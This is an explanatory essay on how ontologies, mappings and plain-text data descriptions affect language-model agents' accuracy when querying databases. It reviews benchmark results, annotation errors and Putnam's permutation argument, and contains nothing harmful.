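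An agent that misreads data can do more damage when it changes records than when it only reads them. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which 11 agents in six departments handled incidents, personnel cases and approvals. The best model completed 62% of the tasks. In many failures, the agent called the right tool but gave it values with the wrong business meaning. Some agents left out the category when told to create a software incident, so the system filed it under the default, "inquiry-help". Others had to link a help article to a case as "applied", meaning that it had solved the problem, but they sent this value in a field called link_type. The correct field was used_as, so the tool recorded the article as "suggested".

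An ontology could define these terms, but it would be simpler for the tool to reject unknown fields and require a category. Some agents also searched for an incident with the wrong kind of identifier, found nothing and created a new incident instead of updating the old one. Others misread the wording of requests. When one request named two people and then mentioned "the former", GPT-5.4 searched the user directory for someone called Former Former. Yu and colleagues present these failures as case studies and don't report what share of all errors they account for.

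### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these percentages depend on reference answers written by people, who misread data too. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and human experts made the final decisions. They found faults in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a widely used subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with more complex queries. The faults included ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

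The most common fault in both benchmarks was a silent semantic error in the reference query, which is meant to define the right answer. In about 58% of the faulty items, the annotator who wrote that query had misunderstood the data or the schema. In a database of Californian schools, for example, the column rtype distinguishes schools from school districts, but the annotators had labelled it "unuseful" and left it out of queries about schools. Another question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, an annotator gave a latitude and longitude in the wrong order, which moved a request for weather data from the Persian Gulf to northern Ukraine.

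To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that were faulty and retested 16 agents. The agents' scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Some agents lost points because they had made the same mistakes as the annotators, such as counting duplicates, which the original benchmark had scored as correct. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

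Zanoli and colleagues did a similar audit of ELT-Bench, the pipeline benchmark. They examined 660 columns where an agent's output differed from the reference and attributed 33% of the mismatches to the benchmark. Most of these were correct results that the scoring program had rejected over their format. For a column described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country", the reference value for Aruba was 4.41, a percentage, and the agent gave 0.0441. This resembles the glucose example, and a data dictionary that stated the unit would have prevented it. Other columns had no clear answer, such as a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", because a season spans two calendar years. Correcting the scoring and removing 30 columns with unreliable answers raised the same agent's score from 22.7% to 32.5%. Three engineers independently wrote queries for those 30 columns, and on average two engineers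 agreed only 58% of the time.

The audit gives another estimate of how many errors come from misread meaning. Of the 442 mismatches that were the agent's fault, 38 came from using the wrong data source and 16 from gaps in domain knowledge, such as taking a driver's "winnings" to mean races won when it meant points. Together these make up 12%, close to the 11% for wrong data in the Data Agent Benchmark. Faulty SQL logic accounted for half of the agent's mismatches and the wrong type of join for another 36%, though some of the faulty logic may have begun with a misread term. The categories count columns rather than separate mistakes, so one bad join can appear many times.

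Faulty reference answers distort error breakdowns as well as scores. Shen and colleagues excluded 1,905 of the 12,340 queries they generated because the benchmarks were not a reliable test of them, and about half of those had a wrong reference answer. Since about half of the BIRD questions that Jin and colleagues checked were faulty, some of the remaining "errors" on BIRD are probably correct queries. Ma and colleagues took more precautions by deriving their answers from the data before damaging it and having two authors independently solve every question. They still accept that some questions may be ambiguous, as the one about average ratings seems to be.

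Comparing one agent's scores with and without a description is safer than using its absolute score, because both conditions use the same reference answers. But a wrong reference answer can still hide the benefit of a definition. An agent using an ontology that defines K-12 to include kindergarten would probably have avoided the column in the school question, and the original benchmark could have marked it wrong for doing so.

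## What formal definitions rule out and what they leave open

An ontology's axioms can prevent an agent from misreading a term only by excluding the unintended meaning. In a small enough case, we can count what they exclude.

### Counting the readings of three words

Suppose an insurer's ontology has two classes, Policy and Agent, and one relation, soldBy. An Agent here is a person who sells insurance. Only two objects exist, a policy and Maria, who sold it.

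To a program, the three words are strings of letters. An *interpretation* gives them a meaning by fixing which objects belong to each class and which ordered pairs belong to the relation. A class can contain neither object, either one, or both, so Policy and Agent each have 4 possibilities. The two objects form 4 ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, and soldBy can contain any selection of these, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. The total is 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 interpretations.

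Now add two requirements like those in the hospital ontology. Policy and Agent are disjoint, and soldBy has the domain Policy and the range Agent. Eleven interpretations survive:

| Where the two objects are | Ways to arrange this | Possible contents of soldBy | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in neither class | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| One in a class, the other in neither | 4 | Nothing | 4 |
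| Both in the same class | 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| One in each class | 2 | Nothing, or the one permitted pair | 4 |

One of the eleven is the intended reading, in which the insurance policy is the Policy, Maria is the Agent, and soldBy connects the policy to Maria. Another satisfies every axiom with the two objects swapped, so that Maria is a Policy, the insurance policy is the Agent, and soldBy connects Maria to the policy.

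Stricter axioms rule out more interpretations, but not every wrong one. Requiring every policy to have a seller leaves six interpretations, and also requiring at least one policy to exist leaves two, the intended reading and the swapped one. No further axiom that uses only these three words can distinguish the two, because any sentence built from those words is true in both or false in both.

### Intended models, coverage and precision

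Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, used interpretations like these to make Gruber's definition of an ontology more precise. Gruber had taken the word "conceptualization" from an AI textbook, where it meant a set of objects and the relations between them. Guarino objected that this describes only one state of affairs. For blocks on a table, the relation "above" would be a list of which blocks are currently above which, and moving a block would change what "above" means.

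Guarino instead treated the meaning of "above" as a function that gives the right list for every possible arrangement of the blocks. A conceptualization is then a triple C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩, where D is the set of objects, W the set of possible arrangements or "worlds", and ℜ the set of such functions. People who use a vocabulary link each word to an object or a function in C. An interpretation is an *intended model* of their vocabulary if it matches what those links give in at least one world. ("Model" is the logician's word for an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true, and has nothing to do with language models.)

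Guarino defines an ontology as a set of axioms whose models approximate the intended models. Even an exact match between the two would not capture everything the words mean. For example, Maria might have sold the policy in person or by telephone, but the interpretation of soldBy is the same in both cases. Guarino wrote that a set of intended models "just excludes some absurd interpretations".

In an essay in *Why Evaluate Ontology Technologies?* (2004), a collection by several researchers, Guarino proposed two measures of how good the approximation is. If I is the set of intended models and O the set that the axioms admit, then

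coverage = |I ∩ O| / |I|

precision = |I ∩ O| / |O|

Coverage is the share of intended models that the axioms admit, and precision is the share of admitted models that are intended. In these terms, a misreading is an unintended interpretation that the axioms admit.

Suppose the insurer also sells policies online, without an agent. There are now two intended models, one in which soldBy connects the policy to Maria and one in which soldBy is empty.

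| Axioms so far | Admitted | Intended and admitted | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 2 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Policy and Agent are disjoint | 144 | 2 | 100% | 1.4% |
| soldBy runs from Policy to Agent | 11 | 2 | 100% | 18% |
| Every policy has a seller | 6 | 1 | 50% | 17% |

The last axiom is a mistake, because it excludes online sales. It removes five interpretations, but one of them was intended, so coverage halves and precision also falls slightly. A checker that used this axiom would wrongly flag every online sale. Guarino considered coverage more important, because precision matters less when users already know what the terms mean.

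The percentages change with the number of objects, so they should not be taken as grades for an ontology. With a third object, the same ontology's two original requirements admit 51 of 32,768 interpretations instead of 11 of 256. Guarino acknowledged that the measures give numbers only for a finite set of objects. Neuhaus, in *On the Definition of 'Ontology'*, found more serious problems in a later version of the definition, which Guarino published with Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab in 2009. That version requires an ontology's models to approximate the intended ones "as well as possible", so anything that lacks one useful axiom does not count as an ontology. It also gives every intended model the same set of objects. An ontology of subway systems would therefore need an axiom that at least 7.5 billion things exist, since every living person is a possible passenger.

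Neuhaus's objections count against using the account to decide what is an ontology. They count less against comparing the interpretations an ontology admits with the intended ones, because that comparison needs only an agreed set of objects.

Low precision is most dangerous when two organisations share data. A second insurer could have exactly the same axioms but use soldBy for the agent who looks after a policy now, whoever sold it. The two ontologies admit the same interpretations, so a program comparing them would find complete agreement. Guarino called this a *false agreement* and concluded that ontologies with few axioms cannot in general guarantee that systems will interpret each other's data correctly.

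Guarino's remedy was to add more axioms or more objects and relations. For example, an ontology of blocks can include their locations and define "on" in terms of them. The insurers could add the date of each sale and the dates of each agent's employment, with an axiom requiring that the seller was employed on the day of the sale. The second insurer's data would then violate the axiom wherever the current agent joined after the sale, but not where that agent already worked there. Richer ontologies are also harder to build and slower to reason with, so Guarino expected people to consult the detailed ones occasionally for reference and run their systems on coarser ones.

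### The permutation argument

Adding objects and relations doesn't remove the swapped reading. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with his *permutation argument* that every theory has such readings.

If an interpretation makes all the axioms true, so does any interpretation made from it by a one-to-one reshuffling π of the objects. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), a class that contained x now contains π(x), and a relation that connected x to y now connects π(x) to π(y). A sentence such as "x is soldBy y" is true in the new interpretation exactly when it was true in the old one, because π is applied to both the objects and the relation. Sentences with "not", "and" or "every" also keep their truth values, since each object has exactly one replacement. Ten objects can be reshuffled in 3,628,800 ways, and because the axioms stay true under all of them, they don't single out the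 original interpretation.

The new objects need not resemble the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives three true sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. All three remain true if "Bolt" refers to the number 3, "Powell" to 5 and "Gatlin" to 4, and "is Jamaican" means "is odd".

Guarino's functions don't escape this, even though they fix the meaning of a word in every possible world. In Putnam's best-known example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), the word "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world and "mat" refers to trees. Putnam chose what the two words refer to in the other worlds so that "a cat is on a mat" has its usual truth value in every world.

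The hospital ontology has a more practical version of the problem. Swapping MolarResult with MassResult and mmolPerLitre with mgPerDecilitre throughout gives the same nine axioms in a different order. The axioms therefore distinguish the property for millimoles from the one for milligrams only by name. Adding a plausible range for mgPerDecilitre would distinguish these two properties, because OWL fixes what numerals mean.

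The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related difficulty in 1990, which he called the *symbol grounding problem*. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols and never to the things they refer to. An ontology that explains its terms only through axioms has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* says the most formal ontologies fully specify the intended meaning of their symbols. If Putnam's construction is right, that claim is too strong, because such an ontology specifies only a structure, and the intended objects are one of many sets of things that could fit it.

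### What attaches words to things

Putnam's *Realism and Reason* (1977) used a related result from logic to argue for a much larger conclusion, that a theory which passes every possible test could not be false, because some interpretation will always make it true. Most philosophers reject that conclusion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam eventually rejected the argument too. Critics dispute whether the odd interpretations are as good as the ordinary one, but they accept that the odd interpretations exist and make the same sentences true, which is all that matters for an ontology.

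One natural reply is that causes determine what words refer to. On this view, "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to say it. Putnam answered that the word "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does, so a causal theory just adds more sentences to reinterpret. Lewis (1984) argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that this misunderstands the theory, which requires the right causal connection to exist, whether or not anyone describes it.

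The specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter described the required unit correctly, but the file did not conform to it. Likewise, a column can be documented as holding readings from the analyser in room 4, but it holds them only if a cable and a program copy the right number into it.

Lewis suspected that causal links do not fully determine what words refer to. He favoured the further constraint that words tend to refer to classes that reflect real similarities and differences in nature, rather than to arbitrary collections. This would rule out an interpretation in which "cat" refers to cherries. It helps an insurer much less, because "the agent who sold the policy" and "the agent who looks after it" are equally natural meanings.

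Putnam held in 1977 that reference depends on social practice and on physical samples that serve as standards. Laboratories rely on both. A measurement procedure links the word "glucose" to something that happens in a machine, and a shared reference material links different machines, as it did for the metabolic panels that Luu and colleagues compared.

Examples make the connection with less effort. In the 2004 essay, Guarino suggested testing ontologies against lists of examples and counterexamples that domain experts could check by eye, much like a children's illustrated dictionary. In the insurance case, suppose someone points to the policy and to Maria and says that soldBy connects the first to the second. Without axioms, that example reduces the 256 interpretations to 128, while the two original requirements alone reduce them to 11. The example and the requirements together leave only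 the intended interpretation.

Real data need more than one example. Adding Tom, who looks after the policy now, leaves five interpretations that fit the same example and requirements. In one of them, soldBy connects the policy to both Maria and Tom, as it would if the word meant "handled by". The counterexample "Tom is an agent, but he did not sell this policy" rules out this interpretation and the other three unintended ones. A useful example therefore has to be a case that the competing meanings classify differently. Whoever receives it must also be able to tell which person is Maria. If the example is only another triple of unfamiliar names, the permutation argument applies to it as well.

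### What a language model already knows

An AI agent based on a language model has learned from a great deal of text how people use words like "policy" and "sold", so it does not start with meaningless strings and is very unlikely to conclude that an insurance policy sold Maria. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the sceptical view that these systems model language and not the world. But to write a query, the agent only has to pick the column that people would pick, and knowing how people use words is a good guide to that choice.

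Lewis described how new terms can get their referents from old ones. A detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" as the name of whoever committed certain murders, and the name acquires a referent because the other words in the description already have theirs. A comment in an ontology that reads "soldBy: the agent who signed the customer up" does the same if the reader knows English. Readable names and comments can therefore connect terms to their referents in a way that axioms cannot, though only tests can show how much they help a given agent.

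Borrowed meaning also has gaps. Lewis allowed that two candidates may fit a description equally well, in which case the term refers to both. If two agents shared a sale, the comment on soldBy doesn't specify which of them the database should record. General knowledge of English also isn't enough to work out private usage, such as how one of the companies that Ma and colleagues studied defines an "at risk" deal.

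An ontology's author may not notice that a label is ambiguous. The encyclopedia compares this to tapping out the rhythm of a tune. The person tapping hears the melody in their head and finds it hard to realise that listeners have too little information to recognise it.

### Errors that axioms can and cannot exclude

Axioms are good at ruling out confusions between kinds of things. The query that matched a trading card's id with a card set's id would contradict an ontology in which nothing is both a card and a set, only cards have card ids, and only sets have set ids. Reasoners can reliably detect such conflicts in OWL ontologies.

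Axioms can also exclude impossible data, such as a policy sold after it expired or a glucose value outside any plausible range. Applying these axioms requires a reasoner that can compare numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very few ontologies use a logic with a reasoner that can handle arithmetic, so in practice a separate program often has to do the comparison.

A checker that uses only classes, domains and ranges will accept a wrong choice if it is well-typed. It will accept either sellers or current agents, because all of them are Agents. It will also accept either the number of pupils in grades 1 to 12 or the number from kindergarten to grade 12, because both are counts of pupils at a school, and either of the two ways of averaging book ratings, because both give a number between 1 and 5.

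The builder of an ontology can change what its definitions rule out by dividing a class more finely. The hospital ontology splits glucose results into molar and mass results, which works because no result is both. The same approach would fail for the insurer's SellingAgent and ServicingAgent if Maria sells some policies and looks after others. She would belong to both classes, so declaring them disjoint would contradict the facts and flag correct queries.

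Separate, disjoint classes for the two pupil counts would be accurate, and a checker could then reject a query that fetched one count when the other was requested. Someone still has to tell the checker which count the question requires. If the agent does that, and has taken "grades 1 to 12" to include kindergarten, its request and its query will both be for the wrong count, and the checker will find no mismatch.

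## Giving the agent an ontology to read

In the simplest use of an ontology, a developer pastes the whole file into the prompt above the user's question, and the model writes its query in the ontology's terms. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, describe such a system for an archive of brain scans at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Its prompt contains general instructions for writing SPARQL, the complete OWL ontology and a few conventions of the archive. One entry in the ontology, slightly simplified, looks like this:

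```
hasHandedness   label     "Handedness"
hasHandedness   comment   "Right, Left, Ambidextrous, or Unknown"
hasHandedness   domain    Subject
hasHandedness   range     text
```

If a researcher asks for all left-handed subjects, the name and label point the model to the right property, the domain shows that handedness belongs to the subject and not to the scan, and the comment lists the permitted values. The model can therefore write the pattern `?subject hasHandedness "Left"`. Without the comment, it might search for "L", and the query would run but return nothing. In Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, the same property is named P552, which doesn't help a model that hasn't memorised it.

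The brain-scan ontology is about 18,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which fits easily in a prompt. A large company's ontology might not fit, and someone would then have to choose which parts to include.

The model can write SPARQL, as it does here, or it can read a description of the data and write SQL. Researchers have tested both, mostly with models that had one attempt and could not explore the database, so the results apply less directly to agents that work in several steps.

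### Insurance questions in SQL and SPARQL

An influential early test came from data.world, which sells a data catalogue based on knowledge graphs. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) posed 43 questions about 13 tables from a standard data model for insurers. GPT-4 answered each question from two prompts, many times over about three weeks. One prompt contained the SQL definitions of the tables and asked for an SQL query. The other contained an OWL ontology and asked for a SPARQL query, which data.world's software translated into SQL using mappings. An answer counted as correct if it matched the result of a query written by a human expert.

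| Type of question | SQL | SPARQL through the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| A list, from up to 4 tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| A calculation, from up to 4 tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| A list, from 5 or more tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| A calculation, from 5 or more tables | 0% | 38.5% |
| All questions | 16.7% | 54.2% |

When GPT-4 wrote SQL, it never correctly answered a question that needed five or more tables. One of these questions was the total loss on each policy, which requires adding up four kinds of payment and reserve from nine tables.

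GPT-4 also made different errors in the two query languages. In SQL, it made up columns, filter values and joins. The paper reports no invented classes or properties in SPARQL, but GPT-4 sometimes skipped a step in the path from one class to another or followed a property in the wrong direction. With both prompts, it sometimes returned an internal identifier when the question asked for a claim number.

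The SPARQL condition relied on mappings as well as the ontology, so the gap of 37.5 percentage points measures the effect of both together. To find out who sold a policy, for example, an SQL query has to select the rows with the code AG from a table of people's roles. For policy holders, the code is PH. The SQL prompt did not list these codes, so GPT-4 could only guess them. In SPARQL it needed only the property soldByAgent, because the mapping already contained the code and the join. Written explanations can't account for the gap, because the ontology had readable names but no comments on individual terms.

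Sequeda and colleagues concede that the result may look predictable, since the knowledge graph contained all the context the questions needed, but they say they wanted to measure how large the effect was. They also note that they tested one model with one simple prompt, that each table held only a couple of rows, and that the questions lacked filters such as date ranges.

Newer models need less help with these questions. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports that on 11 of them, accuracy from SQL alone rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 to 64.5% with two models from 2026. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, but a researcher outside the company got a similar figure on more questions. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Ai (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 38 of the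 insurance questions, giving it only the table definitions. It was right in 78 of 114 runs (68%), a higher score than GPT-4 got with the knowledge graph.

The two scores are not strictly comparable. Ai used an AI judge for the harder cases and set aside six questions, two of them because the reference query could count the same amount more than once. Ai's test also shows that better models still make silent semantic errors. All 36 unsuccessful runs returned a result, and in 29 of them it was wrong. In the other seven, the judge thought the query was faulty and had matched the reference only by luck. Neither rerun repeated the condition in which the model reads the ontology and writes SPARQL, so they do not show how much of the original gap remains.

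### A plain-text description of a retailer's data

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* reports a cleaner comparison on models from 2026. Its two authors work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer. They used a public dataset about a fictional retailer, with 25 tables and 100 questions in five grades of difficulty. Three models each wrote SQL under two conditions, with only the table definitions and with a short document added. The document was ordinary prose and lists, with no axioms and no software to enforce it. The authors call it 4 KB but also give its length as 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

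They scored 99 questions, because one reference query ran out of memory.

| Model | Tables only | Tables and document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

If the document had no effect, gains and losses would be about equally common. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would then occur by chance about 0.15% of the time, and the other two splits are even less likely. The differences between the three models were too small to distinguish from chance, both with and without the document.

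Many of the gains came from facts that no one could infer from the table definitions. In this dataset, "sales" alone means online sales, which have their own table. The inventory table records the stock of each product every day, so the figures must not be added up over time. If a shop has 50 units of a product every day for 1,000 days, adding up the column gives 50,000. The models made errors of about this size until the document gave the rule. It also supplied formulas for measures such as return rate, and the date the data end, 31 December 2009. Without that date, the models counted "last quarter" back from the day of the test and found no data. Most of the remaining failures involved very complex queries or statistics that the document did not define, such as percentiles.

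The size of the gain depends on the choice of questions. Some were deliberately chosen to depend on the dataset's peculiar conventions, and the analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset, though not the questions in their final form. In the Data Agent Benchmark, where agents could inspect the data, descriptions added only one to seven percentage points. The Cube paper also mentions, without details, an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than the models that had only the table definitions.

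Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, judged the answers without being told which condition each came from. Any bias towards its own model family would probably affect both conditions, so it would matter more for comparing the models than for measuring the effect of the document.

The paper also cites similar gains in tests by people who don't sell semantic layers. On the BIRD benchmark, a sentence of background knowledge raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%. However, each BIRD question has its own sentence, which is closer to a hint than to a general description of the database. In a test on data from the drug company Bayer, a context document raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3% on 60 questions about drug safety.

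### Removing parts of an ontology

The Cube test added everything at once, so it can't show which parts of a description matter. Fitch and Kurtz started with a complete ontology and took parts away. They wrote 21 questions with the archive's researchers and automatically produced eight versions of the ontology. For privacy reasons, they used only models they could run on their institution's computers. These were all fairly small models from the Qwen3 family, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters.

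| What the model read | Best result | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full ontology | 100% | 21 |
| The ontology without comments and labels | 81% | 17 |
| A compact list of properties, with data types | 71% | 15 |
| A compact list, grouped by class | 67% | 14 |
| A compact list | 62% | 13 |
| Bare triples | 48% | 10 |
| A dictionary with generic names | 19% | 4 |
| A graph with anonymised names | 5% | 1 |

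The bottom row shows the result expected from the permutation argument. The anonymised graph shows how the terms connect, but a model has no good way to tell which term stands for a subject's age. Readable names make the largest difference in the table, since even the plainest compact list, which has them, was enough for 13 questions.

Each figure is the best result from 96 combinations of model, prompt wording and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), so the rows could differ for reasons other than the ontology. A follow-up paper, *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026), describes the original test as one in which only the vocabulary changed, but the published results come from several models and prompts.

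Some of the results still allow a fair comparison. A compressed version of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 100% with the full ontology and 81% without comments and labels, using the same prompt and temperature. The uncompressed version scored 100% with the full ontology and 62% with the compact list, also under identical settings. The best results with meaningless names came from other models, so the 27-billion-parameter models cannot have scored higher than 19% and 5% there. Choosing the best of 96 results inflates the absolute scores, but it doesn't account for the drops.

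With 21 questions, chance is a bigger concern. When comments and labels were removed, the agent lost four correct answers and gained none. If the comments and labels made no real difference, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. With the compact list, the agent lost eight correct answers and gained none, and the corresponding probability is below 1%. The evidence that names matter is therefore much stronger than the evidence from this table that comments do.

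A second experiment supports the case for comments. Fitch and Kurtz automatically converted the ontology into an SQL database, with a table for each class and a column for each simple property, and tested the models with and without comments on the columns. All eight models answered more questions correctly with comments, by a margin of one to five, and the best score rose from 43% to 57%. In another layout, each table had only three columns, for the entity, the attribute and the value, so property names no longer appeared as column names. The best score in this layout was 52% with comments and 10% without.

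In Fitch and Kurtz's results, the models' best scores ranged from 24% for the smallest to 100%, almost as wide a range as between the versions of the ontology. This casts doubt on their conclusion that names and annotations mattered more than the choice of model. Cube's finding that the model made little difference may hold only among the strongest models.

### Why SPARQL did better than SQL

The best SPARQL result in this study was 100% and the best SQL result was 57%, although both databases came from the same ontology and held the same data. Fitch and Kurtz attribute the gap to structure lost in the conversion to SQL. An OWL ontology can name a relation in both directions, so a query can go from a study to its experiments or from an experiment to its study. In the SQL version, a single column links them, and the model has to know which table contains it. The ontology also keeps each property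 next to the class it belongs to, while the largest SQL table was a list of 182 columns.

The comparison favours SPARQL, though. No database designer would build a table like that for these questions, and the authors expect that a hand-designed database would narrow the gap. Two of the nine questions that SQL missed suit a graph much better than a table. One asks for the ontology's classes and properties, and the other for every property of a particular dataset. Without these two, SQL's best score is 12 out of 19, or 63%.

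More importantly, the authors had developed the ontology by testing it on these same questions. If a question failed, they could rename a property, add an instruction to the prompt or record a synonym. For instance, they added "pseudonym" as another name for the subject ID because users called it that, and one of the 21 questions asks for a subject by pseudonym. Because the questions guided the design, the 100% score shows that this process can fix known errors, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions, which the authors acknowledge may differ.

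Fitch and Kurtz also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which models saw only a terse version of the schema and SQL beat SPARQL by 29.7% to 17.2%. They therefore don't claim that SPARQL is easier for language models in general. The outcome seems to depend on how much information each version of the schema contains.

### A thousand questions about publications

Fitch's follow-up answers the objection about the small number of questions by using 1,000 questions about DBLP, a public database of computer science publications whose vocabulary is hard to interpret. For example, DBLP's publishedIn property gives the name of a journal or conference as text, and publishedInStream gives its identifier, but their names don't make the difference clear. Fitch wrote a "wrapper" ontology that calls them venueName and venue and states what kind of value each has. The model writes its query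 in these terms, and a program translates it into DBLP's vocabulary.

Qwen3.6-27B returned exactly the right results for 56.0% of the questions with the original ontology and 81.3% with the wrapper. If extra rows or columns are allowed, the figures are 74.9% and 89.9%. The model, prompt and data were the same each time, so this comparison is better controlled than most of those in the first study.

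Fitch repaired the benchmark, which other researchers had built, before running it. Most of its reference queries limited results to ten rows without specifying an order, so the database could return any ten. Fitch removed these limits, corrected faulty queries, had Claude rewrite the questions, and added exact identifiers to 266 of them. The repairs seem justified, but the same person designed the wrapper, revised the test and reported the result.

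The wrapper also had an advantage before Fitch repaired the benchmark, though a smaller one. On the original questions, it raised the looser score from 43.0% to 52.9%, but the share of exact matches only from 10.7% to 11.3%. The looser score is probably more informative, because an exact match often required returning the same arbitrary ten rows as the reference query.

Fitch also ran the wrapper with ten models from four families. The best two families both reached about 90% on the looser score, so the good results don't depend on Qwen models. But Fitch compared the wrapper with the original ontology on only one model, so the size of the improvement on other models is unknown.

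### Formality or explanation

Like Gruber's, the ontologies in these tests combine explanations in words with formal statements. Only the formal part distinguishes an ontology from a well-written data dictionary, so it matters which part helps the model.

Explanation clearly helps even without formal structure. Cube's document had none and still raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points. *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*, dbt Labs' 2023 experiment on some of the insurance questions, found that after one plain-language description was added, several questions that had never been answered correctly were always answered correctly. The anonymised graph suggests that formal structure without any explanation is almost useless. It is still uncertain how much formal structure adds to a good explanation.

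Fitch and Kurtz's results give only a rough idea of how much the formal structure helps. Adding data types to the compact list led to two more correct answers, and the ontology without comments, which kept its formal structure, got two to four more than the compact lists. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance. A version with the comments but without the formal structure would have answered the question, but it was not among the eight tested. The DBLP wrapper doesn't isolate the effect of formal structure either, because it changed names, comments and declared types together. It also moved some of the work from the model to the translation program, since one wrapper term can stand for several triples.

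Fitch nevertheless argues that formal terms convey meaning better than English. When the prompt included an instruction to match names exactly, the model also began to require exact matches for journal names and document identifiers, which broke queries that had been correct. In Fitch's interpretation, an English instruction affects everything the model writes, while a formal term affects only the queries that use it. After the first easy corrections, further instructions broke about as many queries as they fixed.

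This is a good reason to be careful with instructions about how to write queries. It is weaker evidence against explaining in English what the data mean, as the comments in Fitch's own ontology do. Cube's document also had side effects, but its gains outnumbered its losses by more than three to one. The formal statements are also just text to the model. No reasoner runs when it reads that the domain of hasHandedness is Subject, and a sentence like "handedness is recorded for each subject" contains the same information.

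Plain text therefore takes less work to start with for a team that only wants a model to read the description. The team may not have to write all of it by hand, since Muller-Molina (2026) argues in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, on the blog of the software company Bodo, that there are other ways to supply what the table definitions leave out. Bodo's system answered the 11 insurance questions correctly in all 220 attempts, although this is again a vendor's result on a small, public set of questions.

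To test directly whether formality matters, researchers could give the same model the same facts, once in OWL and once in prose, and ask it questions that weren't used to write either version.

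## Turning requests into database queries through a formal model

An agent that reads an ontology and then writes its own query can still ignore the ontology. A stricter approach limits the agent to defined terms, and software then uses mappings to write the query.

This technique is older than language models. Database researchers developed it for data integration, which lets people query several databases as if they were one. When the common model is an ontology, they call the technique *ontology-based data access*. *Ontology-Based Data Access* (Xiao, Calvanese and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the mid-2000s and describes its three parts: an ontology, the schemas of the databases, and the mappings between them. The data can stay in the original databases.

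### Two ways to write a mapping

In a *global-as-view* mapping, the builder defines each term of the common model as a query over the databases. For example, the builder could define MolarResults as all the rows of hospital A's table. Software can then answer a request fairly simply, by replacing each term with its query.

In a *local-as-view* mapping, the builder instead describes each database using the common model's terms. Suppose hospital C has only a list of patients who have had a glucose test, without the results. The builder has no results to put under GlucoseResult, but can still state that every patient on the list has some glucose result. This style also makes it easier to add a database, since the existing descriptions don't change. But the software must work out which combination of descriptions answers a request. Xiao and colleagues also describe a combined form, with a query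 on each side of the mapping.

Hospital C's list is incomplete information, so the software needs a rule for what it may return. The usual rule is to return only the *certain answers*, which hold in every interpretation that fits the ontology and the mapped data:

certain answers to q = {a : q(a) is true in every model of the ontology and the mapped data}

If someone asks which patients have had a glucose test, all of hospital C's patients are certain answers, even though no database holds their results. If someone asks for the test values, hospital C's patients are left out of the answer, because many different values would be consistent with the data.

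### From a request to SQL

To compute the average for hospitals A and B, the ontology needs one more property, standardValue, which gives the concentration of any glucose result in mg/dL. The builder then writes global-as-view mappings for the two tables:

```
each row of hospital_a   →   A-id  is a            MolarResult
                             A-id  standardValue   glucose × 18

each row of hospital_b   →   B-id  is a            MassResult
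                             B-id  standardValue   glucose
```

The prefixes keep result 1 from hospital A separate from result 1 from hospital B. The agent's request, in SPARQL, mentions neither hospital (the "a" in the second line is short for "is a"):

```sparql
SELECT ?result ?value
WHERE { ?result a GlucoseResult .
        ?result standardValue ?value }
```

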